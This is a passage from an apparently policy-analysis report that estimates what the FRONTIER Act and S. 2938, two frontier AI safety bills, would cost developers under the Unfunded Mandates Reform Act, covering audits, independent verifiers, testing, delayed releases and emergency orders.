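| Secure rooms, equipment and legal help | $30,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |
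| **Total** | **About $300,000** | **About $1.3 million** | **About $7.5 million** |

In the low case, five auditors work for a month on a short framework. In the low and middle cases, the developer's employees spend half an hour finding records and answering questions for each hour an auditor works, and their time costs $168 an hour. In the high case, they spend a full hour, and their time costs twice as much per hour.

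The first audit would probably cost more than later ones. Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026) advises companies to run a mock audit under a lawyer's supervision first, because the real report will become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. A frontier developer facing fines of up to $1 million a day might well do the same. CBO could reasonably leave that expense out, since no law would require a mock audit.

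Security reviews that a company already pays for can also make an audit cheaper. Alston & Bird (2026) suggest that companies check whether these reviews, such as SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certifications, can meet part of California's requirements. They could help a frontier developer show that it protects its model weights, but not that it ran the biological weapons tests it promised.

### What an IVO would cost

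An IVO's job would be larger and harder to define. The IVO would assess a very large developer continuously and report at least twice a year, or more often if it chose. If new information undermined one of its earlier findings, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

The standard is also more demanding, because the IVO would have to judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. In its 2024 comments, SIIA told BIS that outside evaluators are "not typically in a position to make general determinations" about whether a model is suitable for release. SIIA represents the industry, but its description of current practice is fair, since most outside evaluators test one kind of danger at a time.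 An IVO would have to develop the ability to judge a model's overall risks and benefits, which few outside evaluators have.

The IVO would also have good reason to be thorough, because it could lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to be unsafe. Additional testing would protect the IVO at the developer's expense.

Since the work never stops, the natural unit is a standing team.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
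|---|---|---|---|
| IVO staff assigned to one developer | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Yearly cost per person | $350,000 | $600,000 | $890,000 |
| IVO contract | $1.8 million | $9 million | $35.6 million |
| Developer's own staff | $700,000 | $1.8 million | $10.5 million |
| **Total** | **About $2.5 million** | **About $11 million** | **About $46 million** |

The lowest cost per person is IFP's estimate for a technical employee at a government testing center. The highest is AISI's entire budget divided by its number of technical staff, so it includes management, research and computing. The team sizes are guesses, and so are the numbers of developer employees who would work with each team (2, 5 and 15).

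IVO assessments are the only item in this section whose cost alone could push a bill past the $214 million threshold, and only if developers' staff time is included. At the high estimate, five developers would spend about $178 million a year on IVO contracts, or about $230 million including staff time. At the middle estimate, the total would be about $54 million. CBO would therefore learn far more by finding out how large an IVO's team would be than by refining its estimate of reporting hours.

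Some of the IVO's work would overlap with the yearly audit, because the IVO must also say whether the developer has followed its framework. If the Under Secretary's rules let one organization do both jobs, a very large developer could avoid most of the separate audit fee, and CBO would have to assume that it would do so.

### Who could do the work

All these prices assume that developers can find enough specialists to hire. At 40 people each, five developers would need 200, about twice AISI's technical staff. Even the middle case would require 75, all from a small group of people whom AI companies also want to employ.

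The bill would narrow that group further. A compliance auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its team would need experience working with experts in frontier model safety. An IVO would have to show that it was independent of the whole AI industry and disclose its funding sources. The conflict-of-interest rules do not exist yet, so it is unclear whether they would exclude an expert who still owned shares in a former employer, or a nonprofit that had accepted free computing power from developers. If they did, some of the most experienced evaluators would be ineligible.

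The deadline could make the shortage worse. The one-year period for hiring an IVO would start once a single licensed IVO had room for a client, even if it could not serve every developer. If the first IVO could serve two developers and no other opened in time, five developers would be bidding for two places, and the other three would face daily fines. The price could then rise well above the cost of the work. CBO would count the higher price because firms would have to pay it to comply.

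Other provisions would help limit costs. An IVO could subcontract specialized work, such as the biological tests, as long as the subcontractor met the same independence rules. The IVO's immunity from most lawsuits should keep its insurance costs down. Ordinary compliance auditors don't get this immunity under the bill, so they may charge more to cover the risk.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs exist, how much work they can take on and what keeps others out. These reports would be very useful to CBO, but the first would be due a year after the bill became law.

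### Are leaked secrets a direct cost?

Companies worry about both what outsiders charge and what they might learn. All three trade groups asked BIS to protect reported information from public records requests. SIIA was also alarmed that BIS planned to collect details of advanced models by email. It warned that encrypting an attachment provides little protection if the password is sent to the same inbox.

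The FRONTIER Act addresses many of these concerns. Developers could require auditors to review documents on company premises and forbid them to copy anything or take notes away. Developers could also black out trade secrets and security details in published reports if they explained why. The bill also exempts IVO reports from public records requests. But developers would have less control over an IVO than over an auditor, because any restrictions on an IVO would have to be "narrowly tailored".

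The government would still hold sensitive material, because a developer that redacted a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version. The text is unclear about audit reports, because another provision requires the developer to send the Under Secretary a redacted copy.

Secure rooms, locked-down laptops and lawyers to justify redactions are all direct costs, because a developer would have to pay for them in order to comply safely. The possible loss from a leak is a real cost to the developer but not a direct cost, because the bill doesn't require anyone to spend that money and the loss arises only if someone breaks the confidentiality rules. Suppose a training method is worth $1 billion to a developer, and letting auditors see it adds a one in a thousand chance each year that a rival obtains it. The expected loss is $1 million a year. CBO should leave this loss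 out of the total but could mention it in words.

The developer would have a stronger case if a law itself took away a secret's value, such as by making the company publish its training method. CBO might then count the lost income, as it did for the claims that companies would lose under S. 2934. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by allowing redactions. Handing code and model weights to the Department of Energy under S. 2938 would expose the developer much more, but the loss would still depend on the department failing to protect them.

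## The cost of delayed or forbidden releases

A developer that has a model ready and cannot release it loses sales every day, whereas a leaked secret may never cost it anything. For a popular model, a month's delay could cost more than the developer would spend in a year on tests, audits and reports.

### Lost income as a direct cost

CBO counts lost income because a mandate can be a prohibition, which may hurt a firm without making it spend anything. When a bill would ban a product, CBO measures "the net income forgone because of the ban".

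In May 2026, CBO took this approach to H.R. 8283, the model theft bill, and defined the cost as "any income or profit lost as a result of the bill's enactment". It gave no figure because the bill would affect few people or firms. That reasoning would not work for a ban on releasing frontier models, because each of the few firms affected could lose a great deal.

CBO has counted lost sales in its cost estimates for two bans on ordinary products. Its estimate for the Synthetic Drug Control Act of 2011 included the income that sellers of certain synthetic chemicals would lose. In 2025, CBO reviewed the Youth Poisoning Protection Act, which would ban consumer products containing 10 percent or more sodium nitrite. It put the cost below the threshold because the market was small and some states had already restricted sales. The income lost to a ban cannot exceed what the product earns, so the loss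 is small when the market is small.

Frontier AI has no such ceiling. A developer that barely met the FRONTIER Act's revenue minimum for the top tier would average about $1.7 billion a year in revenue, nearly eight times UMRA's 2026 threshold.

Some members of Congress have treated lost revenue as outside UMRA. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2021 proposal to count indirect costs would have covered revenue lost because of a major federal rule. CBO already counts income that a firm loses because the law forbids a sale, but it should not count income lost because audits raise the firm's prices and customers buy less.

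### What a 30-day delay would cost

Suppose a developer expects a new model to bring in $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day. A 30-day delay postpones about $820 million in sales. That figure would probably appear in the company's press release, but the net income lost is much smaller:

**Lost income = R × (d ÷ 365) × (1 − a) × (1 − c) × (1 − s)**

Here *R* is the new model's expected yearly sales and *d* is the number of days of delay. The developer keeps a share *a* of those sales through its older models, spends *c* on running a model for each dollar of sales, and later recovers a share *s* of the lost income. The shares below are assumptions.

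| Step | Assumption | Income lost |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed sales | 30 days at $10 billion a year | $822 million |
| Subtract sales that older models keep | 60 percent | $329 million |
| Subtract running costs | 50 cents per dollar of sales | $164 million |
| Subtract income recovered later | 75 percent | $41 million |

A month's delay would cost the developer less than the new model's revenue for that month, because most customers would keep paying for the previous version. The developer would also save the running costs, mainly chips and electricity, of the sales it does not make. It cannot subtract what it spent on training from the loss, because that money is gone whether or not the release is late.

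How much income the developer recovers depends on what ends the model's commercial life. If the model sells for a year after its release, whenever that is, a delay only postpones the income. If a rival's better model will replace it on a fixed date, each day of delay permanently loses a day of income. Recovered income also arrives late. At 8 percent interest, waiting a year for the $123 million recovered in this example would cost about $10 million.

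UMRA's yearly accounting makes it harder to offset lost sales with later recovery. A developer that loses a month of sales in one fiscal year may not recover them until the next, and CBO compares each year's cost with the threshold separately. Two developers in this position would lose about $329 million in the first year, well above the $214 million threshold, even though they would eventually recover three quarters of it. UMRA has no rule for sales that move between years. An estimate that counted the first year's loss without mentioning the recovery would be misleading.

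Customers who switch to a rival during the delay may never come back. CBO's estimate should exclude both the rival's gain and the losses of a drug company that had to wait a month for a better research tool.

### Waiting for tests to finish

The FRONTIER Act has no general waiting period before a release. A developer could publish its transparency report on the day the model came out, and an IVO could recommend a delay but not order one. The pressure to wait would come mainly from the developer's own framework, if the developer had promised in it to finish certain tests before release.

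Only the delay that the law adds would count. CBO reasoned similarly about gas storage in its estimate for the PIPES Act, a pipeline safety bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2016). It expected the bill's new safety standards to add minimal costs at facilities already working to meet the industry's voluntary standards. By the same logic, if a developer already spends six weeks on testing, a law requiring the same tests would not add six weeks of lost sales.

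Testing also delays a release only if it is the last job to finish. Suppose a developer needs until June 10 to prepare its servers and launch a model, and its usual tests end on June 5. If a new law adds ten days of testing, the tests end on June 15 and the release slips by five days, not ten. At the $5.5 million a day implied by the example above, the delay costs about $27 million before any recovery.

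The developer could reduce even that by starting the new tests earlier on an unfinished version of the model. CBO would have to assume it did so if this was a reasonable way to limit the cost. Some tests would still have to wait for the final version, because late training can change what a model does.

Recent release dates suggest that testing already runs alongside other work. Anthropic released Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 at intervals of 24 and 39 days, each with a long report on its tests. If a full round of testing takes about six weeks, as assumed in the middle cost estimate for a flagship model, Anthropic must have been testing one model while it finished or released another.

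These dates don't show how long testing held up any one model, since a company can have several in progress at once. To measure that, CBO would need to know when each model was otherwise ready to sell and when the last required test ended. Developers have both dates in their records. CBO should also ask whether outside testers worked at the same time as the company's staff or had to wait for them to finish.

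### Barred from release until in compliance

S. 2938 would ban developers from releasing a model unless they took part in the Department of Energy's testing program. The ban would not cover a developer's internal use of a model, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

The lost income depends on what "participate in the program" means. If a developer complied by enrolling and handing over its code and weights, it might wait five days and lose $27 million in the example. If it had to wait for the department to finish testing, and testing took 120 days, it would lose about $658 million. The bill sets no time limit, so CBO would have to ask the department how it planned to run the program. Depending on the answer, the estimate could be far below the threshold or about three times the threshold.

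The department would have 90 days to set up the program, but the ban has no delayed start. The bill defines deployment to include selling or providing access, so the ban could also cover models already on the market. Read literally, the bill might force developers to stop selling those models until they could enroll, and they couldn't replace the lost sales with older models above the limit. CBO would more likely assume that developers can't violate a duty to join a program that doesn't exist yet.

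### Why fines do not count

A developer that broke S. 2938's rules would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. In the example, the delay costs $5.5 million a day, so a company that expected only the minimum fine might prefer to release the model and pay the fine. CBO could not treat the fine as the cheaper way to comply, because UMRA covers what firms must spend "in order to comply", and a company that pays the fine has not complied.

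Adding the fine to the lost income would also combine two costs that exclude each other, because a developer pays the fine only if it releases early, in which case it keeps its sales. If fines counted, Congress could raise a law's estimated cost by raising the penalty, even though obeying the law would cost the same.

In practice, CBO separates penalties from the cost of complying. In its 2025 estimate for S. 841, a bill that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce with civil penalties, CBO expected that companies would generally comply and that the added federal revenue would be insignificant. It assessed the cost of complying separately. In its estimate for the model theft bill, CBO also treated penalties as federal revenue, which belongs in the budget part of an estimate.

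### Emergency orders

A developer that received one of the FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional orders could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary of Commerce would have 30 days to decide. A 90-day final order could follow, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding for each renewal.

Under the assumptions above, and with no sales recovered later, suspending the $10 billion model for 45 days would cost $247 million. A final order lasting the full 90 days would then bring the total to $740 million. The loss would reach the 2026 threshold on the 40th day, so one provisional order against one company could exceed it.

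Many orders would probably cost much less, because the Secretary could restrict only certain users, uses or ways of reaching the model. A 45-day order blocking a biology feature that brought in 2 percent of the model's sales would cost about $5 million. The Secretary would also have to give the developer a chance to fix the problem before issuing an order, unless the risk was too imminent to allow it.

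An order could also cost a developer more than lost sales of the suspended model. It would cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. A developer that used the suspended model to train a successor might have to postpone the successor too.

The baseline also matters here, because a developer that discovered its model was helping someone build a biological weapon might withdraw it without an order. If it would have kept the model off the market for 20 of the 45 days anyway, the order would account for only 25 days, or $137 million.

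The bill might spare developers some losses. It would make these orders the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Without the bill, officials might try to use other powers that have no 90-day limit. CBO could count the avoided losses as savings only if it could predict how officials would use those powers, which seems unlikely.

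### Pricing an order that may never come

The usual way to price an uncertain event is to multiply its probability by its cost. CBO does this for some federal spending. For example, the Railway Safety Act of 2023 would have created a fund to help communities pay for responding to hazardous material spills. CBO used Transportation Department records to predict about 80 incidents a year at an average of $230,000 each, or $18.4 million a year.

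The same method applied to a $740 million emergency order gives these results:

| Chance of an order in a year | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 1% | $7 million |
| 5% | $37 million |
| 10% | $74 million |
| 29% | $215 million |

The method works well for 80 spills a year because differences between them tend to average out, but it works poorly for a rare order. If an order has a 5 percent chance, the expected cost is $37 million, but the actual cost in any year would be either nothing or $740 million. There is also no record of orders under the FRONTIER Act from which to calculate that chance.

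The closest precedent is CBO's estimate for the PIPES Act, which would have let the Secretary of Transportation issue emergency orders against pipeline operators whose facilities posed an imminent hazard. The Secretary had issued few such orders for the transport of hazardous materials, and CBO expected the same for pipelines. It still warned that an order could impose significant costs. CBO did not use expected value, and concluded that it could not determine whether the bill's private-sector mandates would exceed the threshold, then $154 million.

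CBO estimated the combined cost of the mandates in the Senate's *SAFE PIPES Act*, which had most of the same mandates as the House bill but no emergency orders. The House bill added those orders and a minor duty to share safety information about spilled oil. CBO attributed its failure to reach a conclusion on the House bill to the orders alone.

If CBO followed this precedent, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could prevent it from determining whether the whole bill exceeds the threshold, unless the other mandates already did. CBO would have more reason to be uncertain than it did with pipelines, where it could consult some history of hazardous materials orders.

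CBO might instead exclude the orders from its mandate review. An energy bill, S. 2012, would have given the Secretary of Energy emergency authority to protect the electric grid from cyberattacks. CBO did not review that authority for mandates because it found that the national security exclusion applied. The FRONTIER Act's orders could also respond to cyber weapons, but they would cover accidents and loss of control as well, and the Secretary could issue them without finding a threat to national security. These differences make the pipeline orders the closer match, though CBO could reasonably disagree.

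Either choice would leave Congress without a cost estimate for the most expensive power in the bill. CBO could help members more by estimating the cost of the routine duties and separately describing what a suspension might cost per day, which would not require guessing how often the Secretary would issue one.

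## A worked estimate for the FRONTIER Act

This estimate is illustrative, not an official CBO figure. It assumes the bill becomes law on July 1, 2027, and compares costs in 2026 dollars with the 2026 threshold of $214 million. The unit costs come mostly from the testing, audit and delay examples above, many of which rest on assumed hours and team sizes.

### The break-even

If the bill covered five developers, its costs would reach the threshold at $42.8 million a year per developer. With ten, the figure would be $21.4 million. At $700,000 a person, the rate used above for highly paid AI staff, $42.8 million would pay for about 61 extra employees.

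Paperwork alone would cost far less than the $214 million threshold. The Commerce Department expected its 2024 reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. At about $150 an hour, that is $750,000, or about 0.35 percent of the threshold. To reach the threshold, five developers would together have to spend about 1.4 million hours a year on reporting, the equivalent of more than 140 full-time employees at each company. So if the bill's costs exceed the threshold, the cause will be IVOs, extra testing, changes to models or lost sales.

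### Which developers the bill would cover

Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says the bill applies only to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Publicly available figures support that description for the top tier, though several companies are hard to classify.

| Developer | Likely tier | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very large | None |
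| OpenAI | Very large | None |
| Google | Very large | None |
| xAI | Very large | Whether its parent's revenue counts, if it needs it |
| Meta | Very large | Whether it has trained a model above 10^26 operations |
| Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon | Very large or not covered | Same as for Meta |
| ByteDance and other foreign developers | Any | CBO would leave out their costs abroad |
| Well-funded startups | Large or lowest | Revenue and spending are mostly private |

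Anthropic is the easiest to check because it has filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Either quarter alone would pass the top tier's revenue test of $5 billion over the previous 36 months. Operating expenses for the two quarters came to $28.1 billion. The bill counts spending on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, but not the cost of serving customers. Anthropic would pass the $10 billion spending test on those six months alone if 36 percent of its expenses qualified.

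Only a rough revenue figure is available for OpenAI. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion in July. Anthropic's quarterly results imply annualized revenue of $46 billion to $68 billion around that time, which leaves $32 billion to $54 billion for OpenAI. Google and Meta each take in more than $5 billion a month.

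Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that the June discussion draft would have audited. Meta is not listed. It has the money, but it may not have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Whether the bill covers Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon depends on the same threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, counts Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among the companies with enough hardware for large-scale training, but it was looking for models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Any of these companies that started a large enough training run would immediately enter the top tier.

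xAI shows how much can depend on what counts as revenue. Anthropic reportedly rents computing power from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract that came to light in a filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent (Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*). The bill counts gross revenue of every kind. Just over four months of that rent would put xAI past $5 billion even if nobody paid for its chatbot.

If the rent belongs to SpaceX instead, xAI's tier could depend on a drafting error. The FRONTIER Act counts the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates, but defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Under a literal reading, a laboratory would have to include its parent's revenue if the parent owned it through a holding company, but not if the parent owned it directly. The sponsors surely meant to cover both kinds of ownership, and CBO would probably read the bill that way.

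Large investors in a laboratory do not necessarily control it. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a founders' company that will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters, a trust that can elect a majority of the board, and strategic business partners that hold mainly non-voting stock. None of those partners appears to control Anthropic, so none should count as its affiliate. Affiliate status matters beyond the tiers, because an emergency order against a developer would also bind its affiliates.

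The large tier has no obvious members. It would include a startup that had spent $2 billion and one that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion. The estimate below uses the five most likely members of the top tier and treats the number of developers as a variable.

### Three cases

The table shows what one very large developer would spend in a year when every duty is in force, then subtracts the baseline and multiplies the result by five. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

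| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework and reports | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Compliance audit | 0.3 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| IVO assessment | 2.5 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Testing | 17.1 | 22.8 | 38.0 |
| Corrective action | 0.1 | 3.5 | 35.0 |
| Registration fee | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spending before baseline | 20.3 | 39.1 | 128.9 |
| Less existing testing | −17.1 | −15.4 | −8.6 |
| Less existing frameworks, reports and audits | −0.3 | −1.3 | −4.9 |
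| **Direct cost per developer** | **2.9** | **22.4** | **115.4** |
| **Direct cost for five developers** | **14.5** | **112** | **577** |
| Lost income for five developers, kept separate | 0 | 27 | 274 |

The audit and IVO figures were calculated earlier. The frameworks and reports row shows twice the earlier reporting cost, assuming the yearly framework review takes as much time as the reports.

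As in the earlier example, each developer makes 15 releases a year, 11 of them small updates. In the low case, testing stays as it is now. In the middle case, federal rules require fuller testing for three of the small updates, and in the high case, for all 11. The cost of added testing is the testing row minus its baseline, which is zero in the low case, $7.4 million in the middle case and $29.4 million in the high case.

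The corrective action row has the least evidence behind it. The low figure covers only written replies to the IVO, with five employees spending a week on each of two replies a year. The middle and high figures assume that the Under Secretary's rules make the IVO's recommendations binding. The middle figure covers ten engineers working all year on fixes the developer would not otherwise have made, and the high figure covers fifty engineers at twice the pay.

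In the baseline, the chance that developers would have kept their testing programs without the Act is 100 percent in the low case, 90 percent in the middle case and 50 percent in the high case. In the low and middle cases, state laws already require four fifths of the framework, reporting and audit work. In the high case, they require only half because the federal rules differ more from the states'.

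Testing is the largest expense in the low and middle cases before subtracting the baseline, which covers most of it. The baseline doesn't include the IVO contract, and the contract and the staff time it requires make up about half of the middle total.

Lost income has its own row because any delay would depend on the developer's schedule. The row shows the income lost if one major release at each company slips by zero, one or ten days, at the $5.5 million a day from the earlier example. If CBO expected the delay, it would have to add this lost income to the other costs, which would bring the middle total to $139 million, still below the threshold.

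### When the costs arrive

UMRA compares each fiscal year with the threshold separately, and the duties would start at different times. If the Under Secretary licensed the first available IVO on April 1, 2028, the costs for five developers, without lost income, would build up like this:

| Fiscal year | What starts | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Transparency reports | Under $1 million | Under $1 million | Under $1 million |
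| 2028 | Frameworks, audits and registration, in July | Under $1 million | $10 million | $43 million |
| 2029 | IVO assessments, in April | $8 million | $67 million | $287 million |
| 2030 | Corrective action | $15 million | $112 million | $577 million |
| 2031 | Nothing new | $15 million | $112 million | $577 million |

Corrective action starts in fiscal year 2030 because an IVO hired on the last permitted day could take six months to deliver its first report. An estimate covering only the first two years would show low costs in all three cases.

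The licensing date affects the estimate more than most of the prices do. If the Under Secretary did not license an IVO until October 2030, the deadline to hire one would fall after the five-year window closed. The most expensive year in the window would then cost $172 million in the high case, and the bill would stay below the threshold unless developers also lost sales. This delay would lower the estimate without reducing what an IVO eventually charges.

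### What moves the total most

The next table starts from the middle total of $112 million and changes one assumption at a time. The assumptions that move the total most come first.

| Assumption | Range | Total | Can it pass $214 million alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of one major release per developer | 0 to 30 days | $112–$934 million | Yes, at four days |
| IVO assessment | $2.5 million to $46 million each | $70–$287 million | Yes |
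| Corrective action | Replies only, to 50 engineers | $95–$270 million | Yes |
| Number of very large developers | 4 to 10 | $90–$224 million | Yes, at ten |
| Baseline | All testing continues, to no baseline at all | $104–$196 million | No |
| Framework, reports and compliance audit | Low to high prices | $111–$120 million | No |

Delay matters most to the estimate because each extra day costs five developers $27 million, before subtracting anything they recover later. CBO would therefore learn more from developers' release schedules than from another survey of audit fees.

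The range for corrective action may be too narrow, because it covers only engineers' pay. A safeguard that checks every request also uses computing power for as long as the model is on sale. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its computing and infrastructure expense. That expense was therefore about $9.9 billion, or roughly $40 billion a year at that rate. If half of it went to serving customers, a fix that made the models 1 percent more expensive to run would cost Anthropic about $200 million a year. That alone would take the middle total past the threshold, but the cost would count only if the rules required the fix and Anthropic would not have added it anyway.

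The baseline ranks low in this table partly because the middle case already assumes that developers would probably keep testing. It matters much more in the low case, where dropping it would raise the total from $14.5 million to about $102 million. CBO would then publish a much larger figure, but it would still be below the UMRA threshold.

The total depends mainly on the number of very large developers. At the middle cost, nine would cost $202 million and ten would cost $224 million. New members of the large tier would cost less because they would not need an IVO. One with no testing program might spend $7 million building its tests, $4 million testing two major releases and $1.8 million on its framework, reports, audit and fee. Five such companies would add $64 million in their first year and bring the middle total to $176 million.

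Epoch AI warns that rules based on training computation will cover many models unless governments raise the limits. But the number of very large developers need not rise with the number of models, since one company can train a dozen. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests would also exclude many companies whose models exceeded the computing limit.

The conclusion that the cost falls below the threshold is more reliable than the middle total of $112 million. The true cost would have to be 91 percent above that total to change the conclusion, and cheaper IVOs or firmer voluntary testing would widen the margin. If CBO had good reason to expect IVO teams of about 15 people, modest fixes and no real delay, it could defend the conclusion without relying on any row of the table being accurate to the nearest million.

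The conclusion that costs stay below the UMRA threshold would not hold under every plausible rule. At the same pay rates, IVO teams of about 43 people would be enough to push costs over the threshold, and so would an expensive binding fix or a four-day delay at each company. Team size and binding fixes depend mainly on regulations that the Under Secretary would write after Congress voted. The estimate also leaves out emergency orders.

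### S. 2938 in the same table

Most of the rows would be empty for S. 2938 because it requires no published framework, compliance audit, IVO, corrective action or registration fee. Developers would have to hand over materials and support the Department of Energy's tests. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and exclude the cost of work companies already do for government testers.

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
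|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data, weights and other information | 0.1 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Staff who support the department's tests | 0.7 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Direct cost per developer | 0.8 | 4.5 | 15.5 |
| Number of developers | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Direct cost for all developers** | **4** | **45** | **310** |
| Lost income at the five largest, kept separate | 0 | 137 | 3,288 |

The staff row assumes 2, 10 or 30 employees at $350,000 each. The number of developers varies more than it does for the FRONTIER Act because S. 2938 has no revenue or spending test. That number could also grow faster because S. 2938's definition of covered systems is harder to change. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could raise that act's limits by regulation alone.

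The costs would also start sooner, because the department would have 90 days to set up its program and developers would not have to wait for anyone to license an IVO. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would be too late to reduce the cost in CBO's five-year window.

Routine work under S. 2938 would probably cost less than half as much as under the FRONTIER Act, but CBO would have more trouble determining whether S. 2938 exceeded the threshold. The lost income in the table assumes waits of 0, 5 and 120 days for one major release at each of five developers. In the middle case, lengthening the wait from five days to just over six would bring the total to $214 million. Whether the bill exceeds the threshold therefore depends mostly on how long the department would make developers wait, not on the staffing figures.

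### Compared with what developers spend

Neither total is large compared with the industry's spending. Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over the next 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Some of that will serve customers rather than develop models. The FRONTIER Act's middle cost of $112 million for all five developers equals 0.16 percent of Anthropic's commitment alone, and the $45 million for S. 2938 equals 0.06 percent. The high totals, which exclude lost income, equal 0.8 percent and 0.4 percent, respectively.

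The burden is heavier, relative to spending, for a developer that only just qualifies for a tier. A developer at the top tier's minimum spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI. The FRONTIER Act would add 0.7 percent to that in the middle case and 3.5 percent in the high case. A developer at the large tier's minimum spends about $333 million a year. If it had to build its testing program from nothing, the $12.8 million first-year cost estimated above would add 3.8 percent.

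S. 2938 could most burden companies that the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would leave out. If a startup with an annual budget of $20 million heavily modified a downloadable model trained above the limit, even the low-case cost of $800,000 would take 4 percent of its budget, not counting lost sales.

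## Unwritten rules and the record of past estimates

IVO team sizes and binding corrective action could each push the FRONTIER Act's cost past the threshold, and both depend on regulations that do not exist yet. If CBO's director finds that a reasonable estimate of a mandate's cost is not feasible, UMRA forbids the director to make one. The law does not define "reasonable" or say how fully CBO must explain such a finding.

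### Cranes, pipelines and power lines

In November 2024, CBO could not determine whether the cost of the mandates in H.R. 3169, the Identifying Adversarial Threats at our Ports Act, would exceed UMRA's thresholds. The bill would have required the Department of Homeland Security to check foreign cranes at American ports for cybersecurity vulnerabilities and fix any it found. CBO found that the bill would impose mandates on both governments and private firms, but their cost depended on "regulations yet to be published". The private-sector threshold was then $200 million.

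If the rules covered 200 cranes, a $20,000 software fix for each would cost $4 million in total, while replacing control systems at $2 million a crane would cost $400 million. Both outcomes fit the bill's summary, and CBO had no basis for choosing between them. CBO gave the same one-sentence reason for H.R. 9469, a pipeline security bill in the same table.

CBO can sometimes assess the cost of a mandate before the rules implementing it are written. H.R. 1160 would have required some owners of critical electric infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the Department of Energy, and later regulations would have defined who had to report and what. CBO (2023) still judged that the bill would only incrementally expand existing reporting requirements. It had a baseline because similar companies were already filing similar reports.

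Existing state duties provide a similar starting point for estimating the cost of much of the FRONTIER Act, but not of IVO assessments. The most likely result is therefore a statement like the one on S. 3312, with an estimate of small reporting costs and no finding on certification.

### How often CBO cannot tell

Most bills contain no private-sector mandate, so the useful figures are for those that do. The table combines counts from *A Review of CBO's Activities Under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (Gullo and Gordon 2006) with later counts from the Congressional Research Service. The figures for 2006–2020 are the later counts minus the earlier ones.

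| CBO statements that found private-sector mandates | Number | Above threshold | Below threshold | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2005 | 823 | 197 (24%) | 529 (64%) | 97 (12%) |
| 2006–2020 | 1,367 | 259 (19%) | 885 (65%) | 223 (16%) |
| All years | 2,190 | 456 (21%) | 1,414 (65%) | 320 (15%) |

Since 2006, CBO has said it could not determine whether costs would exceed the threshold almost as often as it has found that they would. In the 2009–2010 Congress, undetermined findings outnumbered findings above the threshold, 50 to 41.

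These counts include some mandates more than once because the same provision can appear in several bills. The figures for enacted laws avoid much of this double counting. The Congressional Research Service reports that 333 laws passed between 2006 and 2019 imposed 856 private-sector mandates. CBO put 630 of them below the threshold and 129 above it, and could not determine the cost of the other 97. Congress therefore passed about seven mandates a year without knowing whether their costs would exceed the threshold.

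The usual reason is that the regulations have not been written. CBO wrote in 2013 that it generally could not know the scope of such a mandate until an agency issued specific rules. Gullo and Gordon also point out that when Congress extends a mandate that is about to expire, UMRA does not specify whether CBO should compare the extension with what firms already spend or treat the whole duty as new. If Congress renewed the seven-year testing program in S. 2938, CBO could estimate the cost at $45 million a year or at zero, depending on which reading it chose.

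The 15 percent average is probably too low for AI testing bills. Of the three AI bills discussed above in which CBO found mandates, only S. 3312 would have made companies meet testing standards, and it was the only one whose cost CBO could not determine.

### What the FRONTIER Act leaves to the Under Secretary

The U.S. Congress text of the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to settle five matters that affect cost.

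| Left to later rules | What the bill already fixes | What the rules would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contents of a safety framework | The subjects it must cover | How much testing a developer must do |
| Licensing of IVOs | Independence from the AI industry | How many IVOs compete for work, and at what price |
| Minimum requirements for assessments | A report at least every six months | How large an IVO's team must be |
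| When corrective action is compulsory | A written reply to each recommendation | Whether developers must build new safeguards |
| What counts as a substantial modification | A definition with examples | How many updates need a new report |

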